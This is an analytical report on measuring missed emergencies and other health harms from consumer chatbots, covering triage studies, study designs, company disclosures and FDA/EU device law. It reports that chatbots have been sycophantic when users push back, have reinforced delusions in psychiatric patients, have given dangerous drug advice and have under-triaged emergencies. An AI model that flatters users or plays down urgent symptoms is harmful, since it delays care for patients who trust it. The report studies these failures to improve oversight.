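The line therefore gave urgent advice to 74.2% of the people who went on to die or need organ support. Of the other 310, it had advised 85 to look after themselves and had referred most of the rest for a further, non-urgent assessment. That advice may have been right for some of them when they rang, because only about half of the 310 deteriorated within a week of calling, and COVID-19 can turn severe after a mild first week. To judge the advice, someone has to review the call as well as link it to the outcome.

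About 30% of the people who died or needed organ support had no hospital admission on record in those 30 days, presumably because they died elsewhere. Investigators needed death registrations to identify these people.

In the linked data, among people with a bad outcome, those who had contacted the line three or more times had about four times the odds of having received non-urgent advice (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 9.7). Part of this association could be circular, since someone sent to hospital after the first call has less reason to ring again. It remained when the researchers used the last call before the outcome instead of the first, but the estimate for the most frequent callers became very imprecise. The pattern gives both the service and chatbot developers a reason to look closely at people who keep returning with the same complaint.

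People who call for an ambulance are sicker, even those who don't get one. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* covers 12,653 adults with suspected COVID-19 who called the same region's emergency line. Of the 2,000 who received no emergency response, 70 (3.5%) died or needed organ support.

### Online triage tools

There is much less research on online tools. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for prospective studies with real patients and found four. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules, not language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently. None measured harm directly. Three compared the tool's advice with a clinician's, and only one judged it by the care patients later received.

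That study was *Rapid Design and Implementation of an Integrated Patient Self-Triage and Self-Scheduling Tool* (Judson, Odisho and colleagues, 2020). The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) put a COVID-19 symptom checker inside its patient portal, so every answer went into the patient's medical record. The researchers then looked up the highest level of care each patient received in the next 48 hours. Of the 174 patients whom the tool classed as emergencies, 14 (8%) went to UCSF's emergency department, 68 had an in-person or video visit, and 92 (53%) had no visit of any kind at UCSF. Alamoudi and colleagues describe the 53% as having had no emergency department visit, but that was true of 160 patients (92%).

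Some of the 92 may have gone to another hospital, whose records the researchers could not see, and others may have ignored the advice. The researchers also suspected that yes-or-no questions identified true emergencies poorly. After they reworded the questions, the share of patients classed as emergencies fell. The visit data alone can't show which explanation applies to a given patient.

The study's sensitivity figure may be too high because it counts only patients who went to the emergency department. There were 16, and the tool had classed 14 of them as emergencies, which gives 87.5%. A patient with a real emergency who followed advice to stay at home would not be counted, so measured sensitivity rises as more patients follow such advice. Linking conversations to deaths and hospital admissions over several weeks would reveal some of these cases.

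Comparing totals is easier than matching individuals. *Implementation of a Self-Triage Web Application for Suspected COVID-19* compared 735,419 questionnaires from a French website with the number of calls to emergency centres before and after the site's launch. This method can show whether demand for care changed, but not whether the callers were the people the website had told to call.

Alamoudi and colleagues note that England announced a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety. People use the app under their NHS identity, so the health service could follow them up as it did with the 111 callers. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually has little more than a user's email address or phone number.

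### The Danish search of psychiatric notes

Investigators can also start from medical records and search them for mentions of chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how a Danish team searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the search included twenty misspellings and found 181 notes on 126 patients, and that two readers assessed the notes. In 38 patients, chatbot use appeared to have made the illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

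The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those in the search, but this is not a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot. The search could also find only cases that a clinician had heard about and written down. The number of such notes rose over time, which the lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, attributes partly to growing awareness among staff. He thinks the 38 cases are a small part of the total. The team stresses that the study did not show that the chatbots caused the deterioration.

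Reiter thinks data from health providers is probably the best way to get a representative picture, though he expects some providers to be reluctant to share it for fear of legal or reputational damage. This data would probably reveal a smaller share of missed emergencies than of delusions. A psychiatrist spends much of an appointment asking what a patient believes and why, but a cardiologist opening a blocked artery has little reason to ask where the patient looked up chest pain.

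### Three designs for chatbots

| Design | Data it needs | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort with consented matching | Conversations, identity, consent, records from every hospital a participant might use, death registrations | People who decline or drop out |
| Late and prompt arrivals at emergency departments | When symptoms began, how bad they were at first, time of arrival, diagnosis, when the patient asked a chatbot and what it advised | People who never reach hospital |
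| Records that users have connected to the chatbot | Conversations, dated visits and diagnoses, permission to use them for safety checks | People who don't connect records, and many who die |

In a cohort study, people agree in advance to let researchers match their conversations to their medical records. Researchers can then learn about participants who later die, whom a survey would miss. A separate organisation could do the matching, as NHS Digital did, so that the developer never receives the medical records.

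Researchers have done this on a small scale with search histories. Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, approached 844 women whose doctors had referred them to a London hospital with suspected cancer. Of these, 652 were eligible and 392 agreed to take part, but the analysis included only 235 (28% of those approached). Technical problems exporting the search history were a common reason for dropping out. A chatbot developer could avoid that loss because it already holds its users' conversations. Linking searches to medical records can also explain puzzling searches. One emergency patient in the Penn Medicine study had searched "How big is a walnut?" and then "What is a fibrous tumor?". These searches made sense only because her record showed a walnut-sized fibrous tumour.

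If one health conversation in 1,000 describes an emergency and the chatbot misses 5.5% of those, as assumed earlier, researchers would need about 1.8 million conversations to find 100 missed emergencies. They could collect that many from 35,000 people having one health conversation a week for a year, which would take about 125,000 invitations at Barcroft's completion rate. This is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The cohort could give a fair estimate of how many people delayed care, but if a tenth of the 100 missed emergencies led to harm, there would be only ten injuries to study.

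In the United States, medical records are hard to link to conversations because they are held by many separate hospitals and insurers. According to *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, researchers there who link people's search data to clinical data with their consent must also comply with the Common Rule, which protects research participants, and the health privacy law HIPAA.

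**Late and prompt arrivals.** The second design starts at the hospital. Suppose a group of emergency departments studies heart attacks and counts an arrival as late if it comes more than six hours after the first symptom. Staff ask every patient about chatbot use. McCarthy, Scott and colleagues (2017), in *What Did You Google?*, surveyed emergency patients about their searches before arrival in much the same way. The result might be:

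| | Asked a chatbot | Did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrivals | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Prompt arrivals | 60 | 740 | 800 |

The odds of having asked a chatbot are 60/340 among patients who arrived late and 60/740 among those who arrived promptly, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2). Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, and a newspaper might report that chatbots double the odds of arriving late.

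Yet the same numbers could arise if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A heart attack that begins as mild discomfort gives a person both a reason to wait and a reason to look it up. Suppose 20% of patients with mild early symptoms ask a chatbot, compared with 4% of those with severe symptoms, and that the answer changes nobody's arrival time:

| Early symptoms | Late arrivals who asked | Prompt arrivals who asked | Odds ratio |
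|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 55 of 275 (20%) | 35 of 175 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Severe | 5 of 125 (4%) | 25 of 625 (4%) | 1.0 |
| All patients | 60 of 400 (15%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 2.2 |

The odds ratio is 1 in each group. It rises to 2.2 when the groups are combined only because mild symptoms are more common among the late arrivals. Investigators could separate the groups this way if they knew how bad the symptoms were at the start. Hospitals usually record how ill patients are on arrival, when the late ones may already have deteriorated. A transcript would record the early symptoms of patients who asked a chatbot, but the others would have to rely on memory.

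Timing creates another false association, between chatbot use and delay in seeking care. Someone who waits two days has far more time to consult a chatbot than someone who leaves for hospital within the hour. If a patient first asked after 20 hours of pain, the chatbot didn't cause those 20 hours of delay. Investigators could count only questions asked in the first hour after symptoms began, or compare patients who had waited equally long when they asked.

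The odds ratio also mixes harm with benefit. Patients whom the chatbot sent to hospital at once count as prompt arrivals, so a chatbot that delayed some people and hurried others could have an odds ratio of 1. Recording what the chatbot advised, as well as whether patients used it, would help to separate the two effects.

**Connected records.** Since July 2026, OpenAI has let US users connect medical records from supported hospital systems to ChatGPT, including recent visits. A program could search these records for an emergency visit in the days after a conversation about symptoms, then compare the diagnosis with the advice, without an outside body having to match identities. It could also check earlier conversations when someone connects their records after a hospital stay.

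OpenAI presents the records as a way to personalise answers, and its announcement mentions no plan to use them to check earlier advice. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it uses them in a response. A routine safety check would be a new purpose, and the developer should ask for separate consent. OpenAI also deletes the synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source, so a follow-up could end without warning. If a user dies, the record of their last hospital visit may never reach the chatbot.

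The check would also have to cover ordinary chats, because in early testing of a separate health space, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside it. Connected health records can change the chatbot's answers, so a miss rate measured among people who connected theirs might not apply to everyone else.

### What would have happened without the chatbot

None of these designs shows what the same person would have done without the chatbot. Advice to wait delays care only if the user would otherwise have sought it sooner.

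Many users have no doctor to call when they ask a chatbot about their health. *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside office hours. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past month, 16% did so because they could not access a provider and 14% because they could not pay for a visit. Some of these people would have waited for care even if they had not used a chatbot.

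The survey also found that 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider, while 22% of users said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 42% of adults who used AI for physical health advice did not follow up with a clinician. Neither source establishes how many of the skipped visits were necessary, and people can't easily know whether they caught a problem early.

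A log of failures leaves out the people whom the chatbot sent to hospital in time. Suppose 1,000 users describe an emergency, and 600 of them would have gone to hospital promptly without the chatbot. It misses 5.5% of the emergencies, regardless of what the user would have done:

| | Would have gone promptly | Would have waited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot directs the user to immediate care | 567 | 378 | 945 |
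| Chatbot misses the emergency | 33 | 22 | 55 |

If everyone in the second row waits, the chatbot delays care for 33 people, because the other 22 would have waited anyway. If half of the 378 take the advice to go, 189 people get care sooner. Under these assumptions, the chatbot speeds up care for more people than it delays until its miss rate reaches 25%. At the 52% miss rate from the Mount Sinai test, it would delay care for 312 people and speed it up for 96.

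The real balance could be less favourable. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people without one. The benefits also come with unnecessary visits. Human call handlers face the same trade-off, and the Yorkshire emergency line sent ambulances to 4,230 people who neither went to hospital nor deteriorated. Even a favourable total would not excuse the 33 delays if better advice could have prevented them, so developers should count the two groups separately.

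A randomised trial is the best way to show what would have happened otherwise, but it is hard to run for emergencies because no ethics committee would let researchers tell people with chest pain to wait. *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* describes how researchers at two Johns Hopkins emergency departments assigned 300 patients either to search Google for their symptoms or not to search. The patients all had less urgent problems and had already reached the hospital, so the trial could not measure delays in seeking care.

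A developer could instead randomly assign users to the old or new version of a chatbot during a staged release, then compare their linked outcomes. Halving a 5.5% miss rate would prevent about 27 missed emergencies per million conversations, and perhaps three injuries. If one in 200 users goes to hospital each week, a difference of three would be too small to detect among 5,000 unrelated visits. Investigators would therefore have to limit the comparison to users whose first messages described an emergency.

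Chatbots can answer the same message differently, which allows another comparison. If a message produces advice to wait in 12 of 50 replays, whether the original user received that advice was partly due to chance. Investigators could group users whose messages had a similar chance of producing it, then compare those told to wait with those who were not. This would remove much of the distortion that makes urgent advice look dangerous in the NHS 111 data, where people who received it were four times as likely to die or need organ support because they were sicker to begin with. The method would work only for messages that do not always produce the same advice, and only while the developer keeps the old model.

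Even a sound estimate of how many patients a chatbot delayed doesn't identify which ones. Suppose the 1,200 heart attack patients were everyone the hospitals treated, and the chatbot's advice caused the whole association between asking and arriving late. Of the 120 patients who had asked a chatbot, 60 arrived late. Among those who had not asked, 31% did. At that rate, about 38 of the 120 would have been late anyway, so the chatbot delayed about 22. A clinician with a patient's transcript and a record of when the pain began could sometimes judge whether that patient was one of the 22. The clinician would then have to decide whether arriving earlier would have saved any heart muscle.

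## What do developers disclose, and what does that leave unknown?

Outside investigators can rarely make such a judgement, because the developer holds the transcripts. They depend on what companies choose to publish, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google appear not to have published how often their chatbots miss emergencies in real use.

### OpenAI's 71% fall

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it runs automated monitors on production traffic to track possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health responses. The share of responses with at least one flagged issue had fallen by 71% in two months. This is a result from real conversations, which makes it more relevant than most test scores, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. The company put the traffic at billions of health messages a week. The table assumes one billion responses and two invented starting rates:

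| Starting rate | Flagged responses per week before | Flagged responses per week after a 71% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 14.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 290,000 |

In the first case, the improved chatbot still produces more than 14 times as many flagged responses as the other chatbot did before it improved.

OpenAI also did not report the monitor's error rates. Flags fell by 71%, so if the false-alarm rate stayed constant, false alarms made up at most 29% of the original flags. They could still make up any share of the remaining flags, from none to all. The true error rate might therefore be close to zero, or the remaining flags might all be real errors and the monitor might have missed others.

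OpenAI also did not separate the errors by severity, so a response that gets the vitamin C content of an orange wrong may count the same as one that gives a dangerous dose of a heart drug.

Developers publish no separate figure for missed emergencies, and a factuality monitor could easily fail to detect them. For example, a chatbot could tell someone with a brain haemorrhage, without saying anything false, that most headaches are harmless and that many people find it helps to lie down in a dark room.

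The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reported that the rate of incorrect health statements had dropped by 71%. That is a stronger claim than OpenAI made, because OpenAI's figure was for flags, which mark only possible errors.

### The mental-health estimates

OpenAI had disclosed more in October 2025, when it estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis. In a given week, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of active users and explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent in about 0.15%. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

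These are absolute rates, and the second estimates how many people describe one kind of emergency. A similar estimate for chest pain or stroke symptoms would replace the one-in-1,000 share that had to be assumed in earlier sections.

But the estimates describe the users, and OpenAI again gave only percentage reductions for the chatbot's failures. Responses in real conversations that did not fully meet its standards had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the topic. If ChatGPT had originally failed 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, a 65% reduction would leave 42,000 failures a week, while an original failure rate of 1% would leave 4,200.

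The same announcement included two other measures of improvement, a review by clinicians and an automated test. The falls in the last column follow from the pass rates OpenAI published:

| Topic | Production traffic, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 | Clinicians' review, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 89% |
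| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

The figures differ for ordinary reasons, since the clinicians compared the new model with an older one and the tests used deliberately difficult conversations. Still, a company that wanted to publish only one number for psychosis could truthfully report either 39% or 89%.

### Test scores from OpenAI

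OpenAI came closest to giving a figure for missed emergencies at a press briefing in July 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Ashley Alexander, the company's vice-president of health products, said that its latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should. She said they also avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time.

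These figures are a sensitivity and a specificity, which outsiders need, but they come from OpenAI's own evaluations, not production traffic. Alexander did not give the number of cases or the conditions they covered. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special instructions, missed 15.7% of messages needing same-day or emergency care. OpenAI's results may differ because it used easier cases or a newer model, or counted only the most urgent conditions.

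Even 99% accuracy would leave many errors at ChatGPT's scale. In the earlier illustration, where one in 1,000 health users describes an emergency, a 1% miss rate means about 3,000 missed emergencies a week. If ChatGPT also wrongly referred 1% of everyone else, it would send about three million people a week to emergency departments, ten for every person who had an emergency. The real number of unnecessary referrals is probably much lower, because questions about insurance or diet are harder to mistake for emergencies than the cases in a test.

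Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards it has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores of 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 64.7 on a version for clinicians, both adjusted for answer length. These scores combine accuracy, communication, completeness and other qualities, so they can't be converted into a rate of missed emergencies. OpenAI cautions that the error rates on its difficult safety and mental-health tests do not represent average production traffic. It says it continues to monitor its safety categories after launch, but the card includes no health results from that monitoring.

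### Anthropic, Microsoft and Google

Anthropic has published an absolute failure rate from real conversations, but for a different failure, sycophancy. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with one million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, or roughly 10,000 conversations. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of all the guidance conversations, and in 18% of those where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not.

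That result matters for emergencies because a frightened user may argue that the symptoms are nothing serious, as the simulated patients in the SIM-UT tests did. But the study measured excessive agreement, not missed emergencies. It also excluded requests for objective information, so it would probably include "Should I go to hospital?" but leave out "What causes pain in one calf?" Anthropic found that people asked about medication doses and infant care, and that some said they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic planned to develop evaluations for such high-stakes subjects.

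Anthropic published test results on suicide and self-harm in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages showing clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. It responded appropriately 91% of the time when continuing real conversations that users had shared with the company, some of which older models had handled badly. These results don't show how many Claude users are at risk or how many receive a poor answer.

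Microsoft has published a study, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), that classified more than 500,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot from January 2026. About 11% concerned symptoms, test results or similar worries. One in seven of these was about someone other than the user, such as a child or an elderly parent. Symptom questions became more common in the evening and at night, when fewer clinics are open.

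The study classified users' questions but did not grade Copilot's answers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether users later sought care, and they suggest that future work link questions to the quality of the answers and to outcomes. Their software already extracts the symptoms people mention, so Microsoft could probably estimate how many conversations describe a possible emergency.

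Google appears to have published no error rate for health answers in everyday use of either Gemini or its AI-written search summaries. It has said that its search engine receives one billion health questions a day, according to PPC Land. In *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up*, Google said that the summaries continued to "meet a high bar for clinical factuality", but it did not define the bar. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that interviewed Fitbit app users about their symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The study tested a purpose-built system, so its results do not show how the ordinary Gemini chatbot performs.

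### Why companies publish selectively

If a company published how many emergencies its chatbot missed, anyone who sued it could use the figure to argue that the company knew of the danger. Scott Winters's suit over his embolism seeks damages and a court order stopping ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. Keeping such figures private protects a company only partly, because a court can order it to hand them over.

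Competition also discourages disclosure. A company that searches thoroughly for failures will find more of them than a rival that barely searches, and may therefore appear more dangerous. After OpenAI published its mental-health estimates, journalists could write about 1.2 million ChatGPT users but had no equivalent number for companies that had published nothing.

Companies also choose what to measure and how. In OpenAI's October 2025 figures, possible psychosis or mania appears in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages, so the problem looks seven times smaller when counted by message. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude did not examine whether Claude reinforced delusions. Anthropic stated this and called the question a critical area for separate study, but readers who saw only the reassuring results could easily miss the exclusion.

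A company that chooses which period to report can make a recovery from a setback look like progress. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's health responses have a flagged issue in February. An update in March raises the rate to 3%, and another in May lowers it to 0.87%. In June, the company can truthfully announce that the rate has fallen by 71% since March, although it is only 13% lower than in February. Nothing suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but its announcement covered only two months, so readers can't rule it out.

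### The case for withholding data

Privacy is the best of companies' legitimate reasons for caution. Microsoft's researchers worked only from summaries with identifying details removed and never read the original conversations. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic withholds results for small groups. Privacy justifies keeping transcripts confidential, but it is a weak reason to withhold a national or worldwide total, because a developer can preserve privacy by adding random noise that barely changes a large count.

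Companies can also fear that people will misread their figures. Heise's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* misread OpenAI's 65% to 80% reduction in failures as meaning that more than 20% of responses still fell short. The reduction meant that 20% to 35% of the earlier failures remained, and those might be a small share of all responses. This mistake is a reason to publish more, because a reader who knew the absolute rates before and after would not have needed to guess.

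An absolute estimate can also mislead if most of the cases it counts are false alarms, so a company should publish the estimate's uncertainty and the detector's error rates alongside it.

Publishing some details could help people misuse a chatbot. In the 2026 pilot that gave three outside groups access to usage data, Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). This affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. Information about heart attacks that a chatbot missed carries much less of this risk. The work involved is a more relevant objection to disclosure, since Anthropic found the pilot slow and demanding to run.

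### Barriers to independent testing

Outsiders can test a chatbot without the company's data, as the Mount Sinai team did. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in that study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional". *Testing the Black Box* (June 2026) explains why such evaluation is difficult. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues created simulated users with different locations, browsing histories, beliefs and social circumstances. They wanted to find out whether consumer chatbots gave these users different health advice or became sycophantic, but they ran into five barriers.

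1. **Writing the questions.** Factual prompts produced stable answers that hid problems emerging over several turns. A realistic test might need a patient who repeatedly plays down chest pain.
2. **Simulating users.** The products did not disclose whether location, cookies, account history, memory or subscription level affected the answers. The researchers could not always reset a session to a clean starting point, so they could not tell personalisation from random variation.
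3. **Reaching the product.** Terms of service, usage limits and software that blocks bots prevented large-scale testing through a browser. Testing through a programming interface is easier, but may bypass memory and safety features that ordinary users encounter.
4. **Judging the answers.** A response can be accurate and still reassure someone too much. Human reviewers are hard to standardise, and a language model acting as judge may share the chatbot's preference for agreeable answers.
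5. **Repeating the test.** Models, instructions and safety filters changed without identifiable version numbers, so another team could not be sure it was testing the same product.

The paper describes obstacles without measuring them, so it does not estimate how much a chatbot's advice varies between users. But its account fits the experience of Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who could not access ChatGPT Health itself.

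Developers could remove the obstacles researchers face when they try to simulate users, access the product and repeat a test. Even then, researchers would still find it hard to write realistic questions and judge the answers. Testing also would not show how many real users describe an emergency to the chatbot, which only the developer can count.

### How far the proposed remedies would help

Gorijavolu and colleagues ask for stable version identifiers and meaningful change logs. An identifier would be easy to provide, but it would have to cover the whole product, because a model's name is not specific enough. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, the July versions remained in use in its Codex and Work products. In its system card, OpenAI distinguished the versions by month of release. A patient who reported advice from "GPT-5.6 Sol" might not know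 which version had given it.

The change log in the GPT-6 Astra system card includes a good example of a dated correction, in which OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores nineteen days after publication because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. That log covers changes to the document, but a health investigator would also need a log of changes to the live product. Even with identifiers and logs, nobody could rerun a test after the company had withdrawn the model.

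Legal protection would address the risk that researchers are sued or lose their accounts. Gorijavolu and colleagues compare these researchers to security researchers before companies adopted safe-harbour policies, which promise not to take action against people who test in good faith. Protected researchers would have to accept usage limits, keep audit records and report problems responsibly.

Test patients look like real ones in the logs, so they inflate the developer's count of emergencies. If 300,000 real users described an emergency each week, 10,000 simulated emergencies would raise the count by about 3%, and by far more in a language with few users. Labelling test accounts in advance would solve this but would let the chatbot treat them differently. Researchers could instead give the developer a list of their accounts after the test so it could remove those conversations from its statistics.

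Audited metrics would give outsiders a reason to trust figures they cannot reproduce. Anthropic's pilot shows that a company can let others study its data without giving up all control. Anthropic kept the right to review the results for privacy, confidential information, material that could aid misuse, and accuracy, but the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. None of the three projects was about health. A safety auditor would need more access than the researchers had, because checking a company's calculations would not reveal that its detector works poorly. The auditor should draw its own random sample of conversations and have independent clinicians grade them under strict privacy controls.

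Periodic safety reports would take away much of a company's control over when it discloses results. If it had to publish the same measures every three months, it could not wait for a favourable comparison, and a missing report would be obvious. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones as its methods change. A company could publish results from both the old and new methods for one period, so that readers could see how much of a change came from the method.

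It is uncertain whether companies would do any of this voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford project that scores AI companies on openness, cites IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that such rankings can change what companies disclose. But none of the three runs a leading consumer chatbot, and companies are probably more reluctant to publish a count of missed emergencies than to describe a model's training.

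### What a checkable claim would contain

An outsider does not need the transcripts to check whether a claim about missed emergencies is plausible. A short set of figures would be enough:

| Figure | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|
| Dates, product versions and number of health conversations covered | Whether two periods are comparable |
| Conversations excluded, such as temporary chats | How much use the result leaves out |
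| Definition of a missed emergency and instructions to graders | Whether "see a doctor today" counts as a failure |
| Estimated number of emergencies, and number missed, with confidence intervals | The absolute rate, and whether a change could be chance |
| Sensitivity and specificity of the detector for each version | Whether false alarms or a change in writing style explain the result |
| Number of flagged and unflagged conversations that clinicians read, and failures found in each group | The estimated total, including failures the detector overlooked |
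| Agreement between clinicians | How much the result depends on judgement |
| Failures by type of condition and severity | Whether a falling total hides a rise in the most dangerous cases |
| Number of people sent to emergency care unnecessarily | Whether the chatbot improved by sending everyone to hospital |

For example, a company might report that its chatbot had 100 million health conversations in a month and that its detector flagged 200,000 of them. Clinicians read 2,000 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, and confirmed 100 missed emergencies. They also read 20,000 unflagged conversations and found none.

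An outsider could calculate that the flagged group contained about 10,000 missed emergencies and, by the rule of three, that the unflagged group could contain up to 15,000 more. If the company later announced that confirmed failures had halved, the flagged group would contain about 5,000, but with the same sampling the unflagged group could still contain up to 15,000, so the total might not have fallen. To lower that upper limit to about 1,000, clinicians would have to read 300,000 unflagged conversations without finding a missed emergency. Outsiders could check how many they had read from the published sample size.

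## Which laws require monitoring or reporting of these harms?

Few laws would make a company publish these figures, or even tell a regulator about an injury. In the US, the EU and the UK, the main duties to report injuries apply to makers of medical devices, and whether a chatbot is a device depends on what its maker intends it for. Newer AI laws add reporting duties, but most of them concern catastrophes or suicide.

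### The intended-use test

US law defines a medical device partly as a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention. Software that tells people whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain could meet that definition, but only if its maker intends it for that purpose.

The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators can infer this intent from labels, advertisements, statements and the product's design. They can also take into account that a company knows people use its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise.

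A disclaimer therefore doesn't settle the matter in the US. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. But it publishes the number of people who ask ChatGPT about their health, has built a space for their medical records, and has told reporters how often its models recommend emergency care. The FDA could cite these actions as evidence of intent. The regulation limits what the FDA can infer from a maker's knowledge of how its product is used, but that limit protects makers of devices already legally on sale when health professionals use them in new ways. It would not obviously protect the maker of a consumer chatbot.

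The FDA appears not to have declared any general-purpose chatbot a medical device. Until it does, a developer that disclaims medical use can assume the reporting rules don't apply to it, even if millions of people use its chatbot for triage.

EU law gives more weight to the manufacturer's description of a product. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a product's intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer describes in its labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention uses that the manufacturer merely knows about. In the 2012 *Brain Products* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a system for recording the brain's electrical activity that the manufacturer said was not for medical use. The court ruled that such a product is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

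An outside legal assessment concluded that the Parkinson's chatbot jAImes was not a medical device, because its stated purpose was to give general information about the disease, and that it was not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Users still wrote to it about suicidal thoughts, and it gave some users dangerous drug advice. Lange and colleagues voluntarily modelled their monitoring on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under that assessment, neither the medical device rules nor the AI Act's high-risk rules would have required the foundation to look for the failures they found.

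### The FDA's January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA loosened two of its policies on health software. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) notes that neither change directly addressed consumer chatbots.

The first policy covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions, which the law firm Covington sets out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026):

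1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA reissued its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. It had previously said this software must offer a list of options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

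The FDA remains stricter about urgent decisions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes two versions of a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events for a clinician. The FDA would not enforce the rules against a version that estimates future risk from blood pressure, smoking and similar data, but it would review one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

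A chatbot that advises patients directly can't use this exemption, which covers software that advises professionals. But it still counts as a device only if it meets the intended-use test. The FDA may therefore regulate software that warns a cardiologist about an imminent heart attack but not a chatbot that advises the same patient. Covington says the FDA planned to revise its separate policy on mobile medical apps in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, and that the revision might clarify how symptom checkers are treated.

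The second policy covers general wellness products such as fitness trackers. The FDA now allows some of them to estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without its review, if they are intended only for wellness. They can suggest that a user see a professional but must not describe a reading as abnormal or guide "specific clinical action". The FDA wrote these conditions for products with sensors, and applying them to chatbots would discourage developers from letting chatbots give urgent advice, because "go to hospital now" is much closer to clinical action than "get some rest".

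### What the maker of a device must do

If a chatbot were a medical device under US law, its maker would normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA. A pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs, would count as a serious injury because it is life-threatening. The rules also cover injuries that user error contributed to, so the company could not refuse to report just because the user left out a symptom. A company can report an injury without admitting that its product caused it.

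Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order the maker of a moderate- or high-risk device to study its safety after release. It can do so if, for example, a failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The company has 30 days to submit a plan and must begin the study within 15 months of the order. The FDA could in principle use this power to require a developer to link chatbot conversations to hospital records. But a developer that replaces its model every few months might withdraw the version that prompted the order before the study begins.

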